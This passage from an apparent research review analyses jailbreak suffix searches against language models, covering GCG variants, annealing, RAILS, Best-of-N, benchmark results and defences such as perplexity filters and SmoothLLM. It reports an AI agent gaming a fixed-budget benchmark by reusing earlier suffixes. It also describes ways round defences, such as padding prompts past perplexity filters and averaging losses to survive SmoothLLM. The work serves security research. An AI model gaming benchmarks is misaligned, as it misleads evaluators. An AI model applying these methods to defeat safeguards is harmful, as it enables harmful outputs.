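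At α = 0.005, T-GCG gained 4.9 points when success was judged by refusal phrases and lost 2.1 when it was judged by GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues do not specify what the standard deviations cover. If they measure the spread of success rates across the ten seeds, the gain has a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 95% interval from just above zero to about 9.5. That evidence is borderline, and it is weakened further because this was the most favourable of four comparisons (two values of α, each with two judges). If the figures instead measure the uncertainty of the averages, the standard error is about seven points, which is larger than the gain.

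On the same reading of the standard deviations, the loss of 2.1 points has a standard error of about 2.0, so GPT-4o's verdicts show no clear difference. The clearest result is that α = 0.01 did worse than plain GCG, with a rate 8.1 points lower as judged by GPT-4o, or about five standard errors.

The experiment also cannot show which change mattered, since T-GCG alters how both tokens and suffixes are chosen. Runs with only one of the two temperatures would separate the effects, and a run with T1 held constant would test the cooling. The published algorithm also returns its final suffix instead of the best one it has found. This is a disadvantage because the search deliberately accepts worse suffixes at times, and saving the best one would require no extra evaluations.

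Tan and colleagues present these results as preliminary and think tuning α further might bring larger gains. Other researchers ranked T-GCG against many rival methods in 2026.

### Refusal phrases against GPT-4o

The choice of judge changed the success rates much more than the choice of search did. The gap between the two judges was 28.8 points for GCG on Llama-3.2-1B and about 35 points for both versions of T-GCG. It was also wide in the other tests of plain GCG:

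| Model | Requests | Success by refusal phrases | Success by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | – | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | – | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o write the coding requests, which asked for harmful scripts. They used only GPT-4o to judge GPT-OSS-20B, because GPT-OSS-20B rarely writes stock refusals in its reasoning. A check for stock phrases would have counted most of its refusals as successful attacks.

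T-GCG at α = 0.005 improved on GCG by the phrase check but not by GPT-4o's judgments. If every reply GPT-4o judged harmful also passed the phrase check, then 58% of the replies that passed for GCG were harmful, compared with 51% for T-GCG at α = 0.005 and 48% at α = 0.01. T-GCG's extra successes on the phrase check would then be replies that avoided refusal wording without giving harmful help, such as nonsense or an answer to a different question.

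Tan and colleagues interpret the higher phrase-based rate as a sign that the replies had moved closer to the target completion, but a check for refusal phrases does not measure that. They also do not report the final losses, which would show whether T-GCG was the better optimiser.

GPT-4o's verdicts are also flawed. The published instructions give GPT-4o the reply without the request, so it can judge whether the text is harmful but not whether it answers the question. They also call the score "safety", although 1 means that a reply facilitates harm and 0 means that it does not. Tan and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings. GPT-4o is probably the better of the two measures because it assesses the content of a reply, but its percentages are not exact rates of harm.

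### Annealing without gradients

A direct test would run the Metropolis rule on suffixes with a falling temperature, using log-probabilities or replies instead of gradients. No such study has turned up, though one may exist. The closest research differs in the target, the temperature or the type of search.

*DeBackdoor* (2025) is a defensive method that uses simulated annealing, without gradients, to search for backdoor triggers, which are hidden patterns that make a compromised classifier give an attacker's chosen label. The temperature falls according to the step number and a parameter that sets the cooling speed. The method searches separately for each label, because a trigger that works for one is ineffective for the others. It searches over the parameters that describe each type of trigger, and this space may be more orderly than the strings of arbitrary tokens in a suffix search. Success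 in finding triggers would therefore not show that annealing can find suffixes.

Researchers have also tried using annealing to improve ordinary prompts, but that search does not have to overcome refusal training. The Metropolis–Hastings attack of 2020 targeted classifiers and ran at a fixed temperature, and the random search that Du and colleagues labelled annealing has no temperature. Most newer black-box work uses other methods. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026), for example, optimises suffixes with a genetic algorithm.

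No measurements are available, so the arguments in the rest of this section are based on how the algorithm works. The numerical examples are invented and only illustrate these arguments.

### When every refusal scores the same

Suppose a black-box search gives a refused string a loss of 1 and a successful one a loss of 0. Almost every string fails, so nearly every comparison is between two refused strings. The difference in loss, D, is then 0, and the Metropolis rule accepts the move with probability exp(0/T) = 1 at any temperature. The search therefore moves at random until it reaches a successful string, regardless of the cooling schedule.

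Temperature affects only moves to a worse string, and a refusal is the lowest score on this scale. Temperature therefore has no effect until the search finds a suffix that works, after which it could allow a move back to a refused string. An attacker who needs only one working suffix has no reason to continue at that point.

Accepting ties can still be useful. Random search that rejects ties keeps testing neighbours of its starting string, and it will never succeed if none of them works. A search that accepts ties can move away from that string, but accepting ties doesn't require a temperature. If one string in 100,000 worked and these strings were scattered evenly, either search would need about 100,000 queries on average, as would testing strings at random.

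Testing each suffix on many requests can give a finer score. *SALSA* (2026) scores each reply 0 or 1 and defines a suffix's violation rate as the probability that it makes the model violate a safety policy on a randomly chosen request. It uses these rates to learn which suffixes tend to succeed, but an annealing search could also try to maximise the rate.

Doing so with 50 requests would take 50 queries per score, and a suffix with a true violation rate of 1% would still fail on all 50 about 60% of the time, so scores would remain mostly flat early in the search. Later, scores would differ between suffixes but be noisy. For a suffix with a true rate of 20%, the standard error of the estimate is nearly six percentage points. Scoring the wording of each reply, as Lapid and colleagues and Jawad and colleagues did, also breaks ties, but the search then depends on how the scoring model ranks replies.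 If one polite refusal scores slightly higher than another, moving towards it may not bring the search any closer to a harmful answer.

### When the score is noisy

Log-probabilities give annealing the graded score it needs, but an interface may return slightly different values each time, as OpenAI's did in 2024. Suppose a candidate is truly worse by 0.2, and the measured difference has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. At T = 0.1, the Metropolis rule would accept the candidate 14% of the time without noise, but accepts it 32% of the time with noise. The rate rises because an error that makes the candidate look better increases the chance of acceptance by more than an equally large error in the other direction decreases it.

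Cooling cannot remove this effect. With exact scores, the chance of accepting the worse string at T = 0.01 is about two in a billion. With noisy scores it is about 17%, and even at zero temperature it is 16%, because that is how often the worse string appears to be better. Lowering the temperature much below the size of the noise therefore does little to make the search more selective.

It also weakens the case for adding a temperature, since a greedy search on noisy scores already accepts some worse strings by accident. Scoring both strings again before each comparison would stop the program from comparing later candidates with a score that was good only by chance, but it would take more queries.

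Averaging also helps. Taking four independent readings of each string halves the noise and cuts the chance that the worse string looks better from 16% to about 2%, but the program can then test only a quarter as many strings. The extra readings would make sense late in the run, when the temperature is low and the differences between strings are small.

### When the search is not really stuck

A suffix search can look stuck when better suffixes are still one token replacement away. A 20-token suffix has about 640,000 such neighbours, and a program with a few thousand queries tests only a small fraction of them. If 100 of those neighbours are better than the current suffix, a random proposal finds one about once in 6,400 tries, so the search can seem to have stalled after 1,000 failures.

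Accepting a worse string does little about this scarcity. It makes improvements easier to find afterwards, but many of them only recover the loss that the search has just accepted. Gradients address the scarcity directly by providing better proposals. Annealing is more useful when good strings lie behind barriers that no single replacement can cross. Nobody has measured how often suffix searches meet such barriers, and doing so would take a lot of computation, since proving that a string has no better neighbour means scoring all 640,000 neighbours.

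### When restarts would use the queries better

Every worse string that annealing accepts uses a query, and so do the proposals it needs to recover. A program could use those queries for new greedy runs instead. Suppose one greedy run succeeds 20% of the time and the query limit allows ten independent runs. At least one of the ten will succeed 89% of the time, so a single annealing run that uses all the queries has to succeed more often than that to do better than restarting. If each greedy run succeeds only 1% of the time, annealing has to beat only about 10%.

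Whether annealing beats restarts therefore depends on how hard the request is. Restarts are difficult to beat on easy requests, but annealing could win on hard ones if it preserves partial progress that a restart would discard and has enough queries to cool slowly. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) runs a pool of independent searches and selects among their final suffixes, though it uses gradients. A fair test should compare annealing with such a pool, using the same total number of queries. Black-box studies often set a different budget for each method, and *Fair ASR* (2026) warns that this makes it hard to tell whether a method is more efficient or has more access to the target.

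A good starting suffix affects the choice of starting temperature. Andriushchenko and colleagues got much of their speed by starting from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. An annealing run that starts at a high temperature would soon lose that advantage, because it could accept many damaging changes before it cooled. A low starting temperature would protect the suffix, but it would also make the search much more like the random search they already used.

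## Comparisons at equal budgets in 2026

Most earlier studies ran each method for as long as its inventors chose, so their success rates depend partly on how long the search ran. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) compared 33 published methods on the same task with the same amount of computation. None of the 33 uses the Metropolis rule, but they include T-GCG, plain GCG and four searches that need no gradients.

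### Forcing ten random tokens

A program draws ten tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, and each method looks for a 15-token suffix that makes the model output exactly those ten. The prompt contains no request, and the task doesn't involve refusals. Because a random string has no meaning, a method can succeed only by lowering the loss, without help from a persuasive template, a lenient judge or an opening the model was already likely to write.

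Panfilov and colleagues also removed most of the methods' jailbreak-specific parts. They took the template, starting strings and judge out of Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search, and required it to raise the probability of all ten tokens instead of one. They changed Best-of-N even more. The original sends independent variations of a request, but the benchmark's version alters its current suffix and keeps the change if the loss falls. It is therefore also a random search, though it changes the suffix in different ways.

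Each run could use 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps inside the model. Panfilov and colleagues estimate the cost of a forward pass as

FLOPs = 2 × N × (input tokens + output tokens)

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings. A backward pass costs twice as much. With 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens, a forward pass takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOPs, so the limit allows about 286,000 passes, or somewhat fewer with the chat markers included. That is close to the size of a full GCG run in 2023.

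The table gives average losses over five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability of one target token.

| Method | Uses gradients | Average loss | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, best variant | Yes | 3.23 | 1 in 25 |
| GCG | Yes | 4.43 | 1 in 84 |
| AutoPrompt | Yes | 9.24 | 1 in 10,000 |
| T-GCG | Yes | 9.95 | 1 in 21,000 |
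| Genetic search | No | 10.51 | 1 in 37,000 |
| *Uniform guess* | – | *11.8* | *1 in 130,000* |
| Random search | No | 12.33 | 1 in 230,000 |
| RAILS | No | 13.01 | 1 in 450,000 |
| Best-of-N | No | 15.73 | 1 in 6.8 million |

I-GCG is a version of GCG that adjusts the gradients during backpropagation. Li and colleagues use the same name for a different method, the one that starts from a suffix that has already worked.

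### What a loss of 12 means

The conversion in the last column assumes that the losses are averages per token. Panfilov and colleagues define the loss as a sum over the target, but their detailed algorithms divide it by the number of tokens, and only an average fits the results. If random search's loss of 12.33 were a sum over ten tokens, each token would have had a probability of about 29%. Even for the lowest-ranked method, with a loss of 17.77, the probability would have been 17%, which is implausible for a search that failed.

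A model that gave equal probability to every token in a 150,000-token vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.9 per token. For Llama 2, which has 32,000 tokens, the loss would be 10.4, and the average over the five models is 11.8. Random search, RAILS and Best-of-N all finished with losses above that average. A loss can be this high because a language model concentrates its probability on plausible text, which leaves a random token with less than an equal share.

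Those searches still made some progress. If an untouched suffix scores about as badly as the lowest-ranked method, random search made each target token about 230 times as likely. But neither random search's result nor GCG's was useful for forcing the model to output the target string, since a loss of 4.43 per token gives the whole string a probability of about 6 in 10^20.

COLD-Attack, the lowest-ranked method, is related to annealing. It uses Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps and, like the Metropolis rule, comes from the simulation of physical systems. However, it works on continuous quantities and converts the result to tokens, a step that also hurt PEZ and GBDA in 2023, so its low rank is probably weak evidence about random acceptance.

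### T-GCG's low rank

T-GCG, which makes two of GCG's choices by sampling with a temperature, had a higher loss than GCG on all five models. On Llama 2 its loss was 9.69, barely better than the 9.82 of random search without gradients. This is stronger evidence against T-GCG than Tan and colleagues' own experiment, in which T-GCG and GCG were hard to tell apart.

The settings may explain some of the gap. Tan and colleagues cooled the token temperature over runs of 200 steps. If the benchmark kept that schedule and their batch size of 100, its limit allowed about 2,800 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the token temperature was close to zero for more than nine-tenths of the run. The suffix temperature, by contrast, can be too high because it is proportional to the loss. At a loss of 10 it is ten times as high as at a loss of 1, and the search often passes over its best candidate.

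Tuning can change a method's rank, but it seems not to have put T-GCG among the best. Panfilov and colleagues chose 25 methods with low average losses, which should have included T-GCG given its rank, and ran 100 trials of an automatic tuning program, Optuna, on each. They then tested the 12 best configurations, which do not include T-GCG, on new targets. Tuning lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, but raised another method's from 4.47 to 6.03 because Optuna had adjusted the settings on one model and they did not suit the others.

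### How far the ranking applies to jailbreaks

Forcing ten random tokens is much harder than obtaining an affirmative opening. A model that spread its probability evenly over 150,000 tokens would have a total loss of about 119 on the random string. In the chess example, nearly all of the opening's total loss of 7.2 came from the first token. Random tokens do not follow from one another, so the search has to lower the loss on each one separately.

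Gradients matter more on the harder task of eliciting an exact string. Zou and colleagues saw the same pattern on Llama 2 in 2023, where GCG's lead over AutoPrompt was far wider on exact strings than on individual requests. A search without gradients can therefore optimise poorly and still find suffixes that work.

Faster-GCG gives a reason not to use the benchmark to rank jailbreaks. Li and colleagues found it slightly better than GCG on harmful requests at equal numbers of evaluations, but its average loss on random tokens was 10.8, more than twice GCG's. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a method may rank poorly because it depends on the parts they removed.

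There is also evidence that benchmark results help predict success in real attacks. In a separate test, the attacker had to make Meta-SecAlign-70B output one fixed, harmless word by adding text to a document. The model was told not to obey the document, and its developers had trained it to resist such instructions. The best methods developed on random tokens succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method. All of these methods use gradients, so the result does not show whether the ranking of gradient-free searches also holds in real attacks.

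### RAILS, a local search without gradients

RAILS did badly in the benchmark, although Nurlanov and colleagues, who introduced it in January 2026, present it as equal to gradient methods. It is a grey-box search that needs no template. At each step it makes about a thousand randomly altered copies of the current suffix, computes the loss of each and moves to the best one, so it is essentially GCG without the gradient shortlist.

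One addition is a stricter loss. For token k of the target opening, it is

- −log p(yk | x, s, y1, …, yk−1) if the model's most likely token matches the target at every earlier position
- a large constant C if any earlier position fails to match

The search minimises a weighted mixture of this loss and the ordinary one. For example, an opening might have token probabilities of 0.001, 0.8 and 0.9, with a refusal as the model's most likely first token. If C is set to 10 for illustration, the strict loss averages (6.9 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 9.0. Raising the second probability to 0.99 lowers the ordinary loss but leaves the strict one unchanged. Raising the first to 0.5, which makes the target token the most likely, cuts the strict loss to 0.3.

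This loss would hinder annealing because the penalty turns a moderate barrier into a very high one. A change that loses the first token again raises the loss by 8.6, and at T = 1 the Metropolis rule accepts such a change about once in 5,600 proposals.

The other addition is a history of every suffix tested. At the end of a run, RAILS picks 100 of them, half for their low loss and half as the best suffixes from randomly chosen steps. It tests these on the model whose loss it minimised, and a classifier checks the replies. Up to 20 suffixes that pass are used in the final attack. Choosing partly from different steps raised success at the checking stage from about 78% to 86%, because the suffixes with the lowest losses tend to be near-copies of one another. Annealing accepts worse strings during the search because they may lead to better ones, whereas RAILS goes back to some of them afterwards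 to check whether they already work.

Nurlanov and colleagues measured each addition on Llama 2, with 250,000 evaluations and a 20-token suffix:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45% (± 5) |
| RAILS without its additions | 42% (± 4) |
| RAILS without the strict loss | 77% (± 1) |
| RAILS with one final attempt | 78% (± 3) |
| Full RAILS | 80% (± 2) |

The strict loss adds about three points and the extra final attempts about two, so the history accounts for most of the improvement. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that closing the gap between a low loss and a harmful reply matters more than access to gradients. But GCG submitted one suffix without checking the model's reply, while RAILS could check 100. GCG could also keep a history, but the experiment does not test this. The like-for-like result is 42% against 45%, a difference well within the error.

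That near-tie is compatible with the benchmark, where RAILS scored 11.11 on Llama 2 and GCG 4.15. Once the opening is likely enough, lowering the loss further no longer raises the success rate, so a better optimiser may gain nothing. The strict loss may also have harmed RAILS on random targets, since it puts most of its weight on the first token until that token is right and little on the other nine. Panfilov and colleagues say they gave every method the standard loss, but they list RAILS among those that needed no adaptation, so it is unclear which loss RAILS used.

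### Searching on several vocabularies at once

A practical advantage of dropping gradients is that one suffix can be optimized against models with different tokenizers. A gradient estimate refers to tokens in one model's vocabulary, and another model may split the same text differently. RAILS changes the string, tokenizes it separately for each model and adds up the losses, giving more weight to models that still refuse. Annealing without gradients could do the same.

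Nurlanov and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and tested them on closed models from 2023 and 2024. Each percentage they report corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 41.

| Models used in the search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
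| GCG's transfer attack | 53.5% | 19.5% | 12.5% |

The headline comparison takes the best RAILS figure for each closed model from the second and third rows. With Llama 2 in the group, RAILS did worse than GCG on GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 raised success on GPT-4 Turbo from five requests to nine but lowered it on the other two models. RAILS has a large advantage over GCG on Gemini with either group. The evidence is weaker for the claim that a more varied group always transfers better, since adding Vicuna and Qwen to Llama 2 gained nothing on GPT-4 Turbo.

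### What AI agents added when progress stalled

Panfilov and colleagues built their benchmark mainly to see whether AI agents could design better search methods. An agent, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and results of the earlier methods, wrote a new method and tested it, repeating this cycle about 100 times without ever writing suffixes itself.

The best designs for random tokens averaged a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned earlier method. These designs hold a weighted mixture of tokens at each position and gradually narrow it to one token, following gradients throughout. On Llama 2, however, the two best designs had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, no better than plain GCG at 4.15 and clearly worse than tuned GCG at 3.05.

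Agents mostly combined published ideas and adjusted settings. When that stopped helping, Claude tried ways to get a search unstuck. Panfilov and colleagues regard these as the main source of new ideas, and some of them resemble parts of annealing.

Claude lowered a temperature during a search against a safeguard model. The temperature controlled which tokens the search proposed, not whether it accepted a worse string. The best training loss fell from 1.836 to 1.188 over 26 further variants, but other settings also changed, so the effect of cooling alone is unknown. The published listing of the most successful method from the safeguard-model run has a constant temperature. In the random-token run, a different method with a falling temperature reached a loss of only 11.9, when the best loss was already below 1.

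Another method counted the steps since the last improvement and replaced some tokens at random when the count grew too high. Its best version reached a training loss of 0.369, higher than the 0.116 already reached by a design without this mechanism.

Claude also tried iterated local search. In one safeguard run, it reached a loss of 2.125, much worse than the record. In another run, it became part of the best method, which returns to its best suffix at regular intervals, replaces several tokens at random and restarts GCG from there. The method replaces fewer tokens as the run goes on. Panfilov and colleagues call this an annealing schedule, but unlike simulated annealing, the method has no rule for accepting a worse suffix with a probability that depends on its loss.

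Both runs targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reads a message and a safety policy and decides whether the policy allows the message. An attack succeeds if the model labels a harmful message as safe. Agents developed their methods on one harmful query, and Panfilov and colleagues measured success on 40 other queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

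| Method | Loss on the training query | Loss on new queries | Success on new queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, best earlier method | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Best method, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Best method, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

I-GCG reached the lowest of these losses on the training query but the highest on new queries, so it overfitted rather than optimised poorly. Iterated local search may have helped, but the winning method also combined several good token replacements at each step and changed how many candidates it tested. Panfilov and colleagues did not remove these changes one at a time.

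The gap is probably somewhat too large, because Panfilov and colleagues reported the version of the method from each run with the highest success rate on the 40 new queries, which favours versions that scored well by chance. The figures also differ within and between versions of the paper. The abstract of an earlier version gives 40% for the agents' best method and at most 10% for existing ones. An appendix to the later version still gives 40% for the method that its main results put at 75%. The agents lead in both, but the size of the lead depends on details of the evaluation. All of these are white-box results, since every method in the table needs the safeguard model's gradients.

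One agent also cheated by searching for lucky random starting points and beginning each run from the previous run's best suffix. This cut the training loss to 0.028 but didn't help on new queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues had openly used a similar method, starting from a suffix that worked on an easier request. Reusing a suffix this way is cheating under a fixed budget because the search that found it isn't counted.

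### Computation or queries

A limit on FLOPs suits methods that use gradients, because by the benchmark's formula one gradient adds less than 1% to the FLOPs of a GCG step. A black-box attacker cannot compute that gradient however many FLOPs are allowed, and is limited mainly by access to the target.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for FLOPs as a common measure. They do not depend on hardware or batching, and they put gradient steps, calls to an attacking model and calls to the target on one scale. *Fair ASR* counts calls to the target instead. Every black-box attack must make these calls, and providers limit them and monitor them for abuse. Anyone can also count them, whereas the number of FLOPs a closed model uses is unknown.

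Counting calls and counting FLOPs can give very different results. Suppose one search makes a call that uses 25 tokens to read the probabilities of a fixed opening, and another makes a call that uses 500 tokens to read a full reply. Each has made one call, but the second has used 20 times as many FLOPs. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) sets no shared limit. To reproduce each attack faithfully, it uses the settings from the attack's original publication, and it reports the average number of tokens per query alongside the success rate. These figures show which attacks use many tokens per query, but not how well those attacks would do with a smaller budget.

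Even under one measure, the ranking of attacks can reverse with the size of the limit. *Fair ASR* compares Best-of-N with TAP, which uses an attacking language model to write and refine prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Across five models, Best-of-N averaged 81.3% at 100 calls and beat six of the seven attacks that relied on a language model or on evolving prompts.

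Best-of-N thus ranks near the bottom of one 2026 comparison and near the top of another. The benchmark by Panfilov and colleagues tested a modified version on a task where rewording the request does not help. *Fair ASR* tested the original version on real requests, with Llama Guard 4 as the judge.

None of the 11 attacks in *Fair ASR* searches for suffixes made of arbitrary tokens, and 100 calls would be too few for a search that started from scratch. RAILS needed an average of 173 steps, or about 177,000 evaluations, for its first success on Llama 2. On Vicuna it needed 12 steps, or about 12,000 evaluations. Under a tight limit on calls, a suffix search would have to run on open models and send only finished strings to the target.

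This dispute matters little for a test of annealing itself, because the Metropolis rule needs only one random number per proposal. If annealing and greedy random search test the same number of strings, they use the same number of calls and practically the same FLOPs. The choice of measure matters when one of the methods uses gradients.

### Barriers in Best-of-N

A paper on Best-of-N from September 2026 uses language that sounds close to annealing. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, treats a jailbreak as the crossing of a barrier between safe and unsafe replies. For one variation of a request, the probability of an unsafe reply is

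p = exp(−α − η/Ts)

with a maximum of 1. Here Ts is the sampling temperature, not the annealing temperature. The value of α belongs to the request and is the same for all its variations, while η is a random height that differs from one variation to the next.

Biroli calls α an entropic barrier, like a narrow passage that is hard to find at any temperature. The height η is an energetic barrier, which is easier to cross at higher temperatures. If α = 2 and η = 1, the chance of an unsafe reply is 5.0% at Ts = 1 and 1.8% at Ts = 0.5. If η were 0, the chance would be 13.5% at both temperatures, which is the most that any variation can reach when α = 2.

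Fitting the model to Qwen2.5-7B gives an average α of 0.56 before safety and instruction training and 2.14 after it, so the ceiling for a typical request falls from 57% to 12%. Among other developers' models, Biroli found that most of the resistance comes from α in Gemma-2-9B and from η in Llama-3.1-8B.

The model predicts well within its own setting. Biroli fitted its parameters on up to 100 variations per request, then predicted how many requests to two Qwen models would survive 10,000 variations. The typical error was about 23%, compared with 66% and 95% for an earlier statistical model. The measured power kept changing, which contradicts the common claim that failures decline as a fixed power of the number of attempts.

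Most of these experiments added noise to the embeddings, which requires white-box access, though a smaller test with altered characters gave a similar pattern. The barrier heights also depend on which classifier judges the replies. On the same replies, one classifier flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. In a blind check, people judged 14% of the replies flagged by the first classifier and 79% of those flagged by the second to be harmful.

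The factor exp(−η/Ts) has the same form as the Metropolis rule's exp(−D/T) but describes a different event. In Biroli's model, the target crosses a barrier while it generates one reply, whereas in annealing, a search program crosses a barrier by moving to a worse suffix. Best-of-N has no current string to move from, and nothing cools during the attack. The fitted heights therefore cannot substitute for d*, the climb that determines how slowly annealing must cool. Biroli also states that the model does not describe iterative attacks such as GCG.

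Its central assumption is that each variation's height is independent of the others, so a good result doesn't help predict which variation to try next. If suffixes behaved that way, annealing could do no better than testing strings at random. The steady fall in loss during GCG and random search shows instead that changing a good suffix slightly often gives another fairly good one.

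## Defences from 2023 to 2026

A suffix search makes progress because small changes to a good suffix often leave it fairly good, and because each query shows whether the last change helped. Some defences disrupt one of these conditions. Others reject the finished string or check the model's reply before the user sees it. Most defences did well against attacks that already existed but much worse against attacks adapted to them.

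### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that are very improbable as text. For a prompt of N tokens, x1 to xN,

log perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p(x1) + log p(x2 | x1) + … + log p(xN | x1, …, xN−1)]

where p is the probability a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. At a perplexity of 20, predicting the next token is on average as hard as guessing one of 20 equally likely options. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a simple way to set the threshold, which is to choose the lowest value that lets through every prompt in an ordinary sample.

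GCG suffixes tend to exceed such a threshold because GCG's loss rewards only the target opening, not readable text. If a 20-token request has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 100,000, the combined prompt has a perplexity of about 1,400. In tests by Du and colleagues, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 71% to 9% on Vicuna-13B and from 28% to 4% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

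The same filter had no effect on the random search with a template, which kept its success rates of 94%, 85% and 77% on the three models. The template is probably the reason, because perplexity is an average and a long stretch of readable rules offsets a short stretch of noise. In the example above, adding 400 tokens of prose with a perplexity of 5 would lower the perplexity of the whole prompt to about 8, which is less than that of the request without any suffix.

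Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, deliberately exploited this weakness. They gave the defender a harmless task in which failure meant any output containing the word "purple". They trained three models to avoid the word and added a perplexity filter. This combined defence stopped every prompt with an ordinary GCG suffix. When they placed a simple prose passage, repeated several times, before each prompt, the defence stopped none of the prompts on one model, 6.7% on another and 24.2% on the third.

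Nearly all the padded prompts had a lower perplexity than any ordinary prompt. A filter that blocked unusually low perplexity as well as high would therefore have caught this version of the attack, although Kim and colleagues conclude that no filter based on perplexity or length could have worked. An attacker could respond with less predictable padding. A filter that scores short stretches of text separately would be harder to defeat with padding, but it might also block computer code or rare names.

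Perplexity filters often miss attacks written in fluent text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector at five thresholds on 3,000 records of readable attacks against locally run models. The detector flagged none of them at any threshold, and 346 of the attacks succeeded. Results are mixed for PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter was the strongest defence it tested against GCG but failed completely against PAIR. Robey and colleagues, however, found that a perplexity filter reduced PAIR's success by 32% across four models. The two filters may have used different thresholds.

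A search can also account for a perplexity filter by adding a multiple of the log perplexity to its loss. The Metropolis–Hastings attack of 2020 already had such a term, and annealing could use it without gradients. The filter then makes the search harder, because fewer strings are both readable and effective.

### SmoothLLM

The SmoothLLM defence relies on GCG's suffixes being easy to break by changing a few characters. Suffix searches can still progress steadily because they make smaller changes, usually replacing one token out of 20 at a time. The attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, so randomly changing 10% of the prompt alters about nine characters of the suffix. If these fall at random, they damage about seven of its 20 tokens.

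Robey and colleagues use this fragility as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a percentage q of the characters in each one.
2. Send every copy to the model and have a judge mark each reply as harmful or not.
3. Take a vote. If more than half of the replies are harmful, the verdict is "harmful", and otherwise it is "safe".
4. Return one of the replies that agrees with the verdict.

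If each copy independently produces a harmful reply with probability h, the chance that the defence returns one is

P(failure) = sum over all k > N/2 of C(N, k) × h^k × (1 − h)^(N−k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. With ten copies, the defence fails 0.6% of the time at h = 0.2, 17% at h = 0.4 and 63% at h = 0.6. Voting suppresses attacks that usually break when the text changes and strengthens those that usually survive.

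SmoothLLM, using random character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt, cut GCG's success from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. With two copies, the rates were 13.9% and 3.1%. Robey and colleagues also report near-zero success against SmoothLLM for the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues. Du and colleagues found that SmoothLLM reduced that attack's success from 85% to 3% on Llama-3-8B, but the attack still succeeded on 80% of requests on Qwen and 69% on Vicuna. A readable template remains understandable with some typing errors, so character swaps do less damage to an attack that relies on one.

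The main drawback is that each user request becomes N requests to the model. Du and colleagues measured an average delay of 39 seconds. Answers also get worse because the model is replying to damaged text. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

Robey and colleagues propose a variant that restores the lost quality by returning the reply to the undamaged prompt whenever the verdict is "safe". As they describe it, the variant would fail against a suffix that works only when intact, because all the damaged copies would produce safe replies and the rule would then return the harmful reply to the original prompt. But they report that the variant was about as robust as the standard version, so the description probably leaves out a step.

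A search that queries the defended model directly gets a noisier score, because the same suffix can succeed on one call and fail on the next. The vote also hides early progress. Raising h from 0.05 to 0.2 makes the suffix much more likely to survive the damage, but the defence still returns a harmful reply less than 1% of the time, so a search that records only success or failure would rarely detect the improvement. An attacker with the weights can avoid this by averaging the loss over many damaged copies and looking for a suffix that survives the damage.

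Robey and colleagues tested whether GCG could find suffixes that defeat SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in the prompt. Because these changes block gradients, the researchers optimised the suffixes against a substitute that blurs the tokens, then tried them on SmoothLLM. They worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. The test covered only one optimiser and one substitute. Random search and annealing need no gradient, so they could minimise the average loss over randomly changed prompts without a substitute.

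### Hiding the score and watching the queries

A provider can weaken grey-box search by withholding log-probabilities. OpenAI limited them when it changed its interface so that adding a bonus to a chosen token, as Sitawarin and colleagues did, no longer affected the reported values. Andriushchenko and colleagues report the change without giving a date or reason, so it may not have been a response to jailbreaks.

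Withholding these numbers deprives an attacker of a lot of information. Suppose the opening word has a probability of 0.001 with one suffix and 0.002 with another. An attacker who can see both values can tell the suffixes apart with two queries. Without them, the attacker has to count how often the word appears, and would need about 12,000 replies to each suffix before the expected difference was twice its standard error.

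Withholding log-probabilities affects only searches that use them as a score. In 2024, for example, prefilling and transferred suffixes worked on Claude models that provided no log-probabilities. Searches that score the wording of replies also still work, although that score is less reliable.

Providers can also look for signs of the search. A random search sends thousands of prompts that share the same request and differ by a few tokens, and the model refuses most of them. Ordinary software also sends repetitive prompts, but they rarely lead to long runs of refusals. Annealing would be just as easy to detect, because each proposal makes only one small change to the current string, even at a high temperature.

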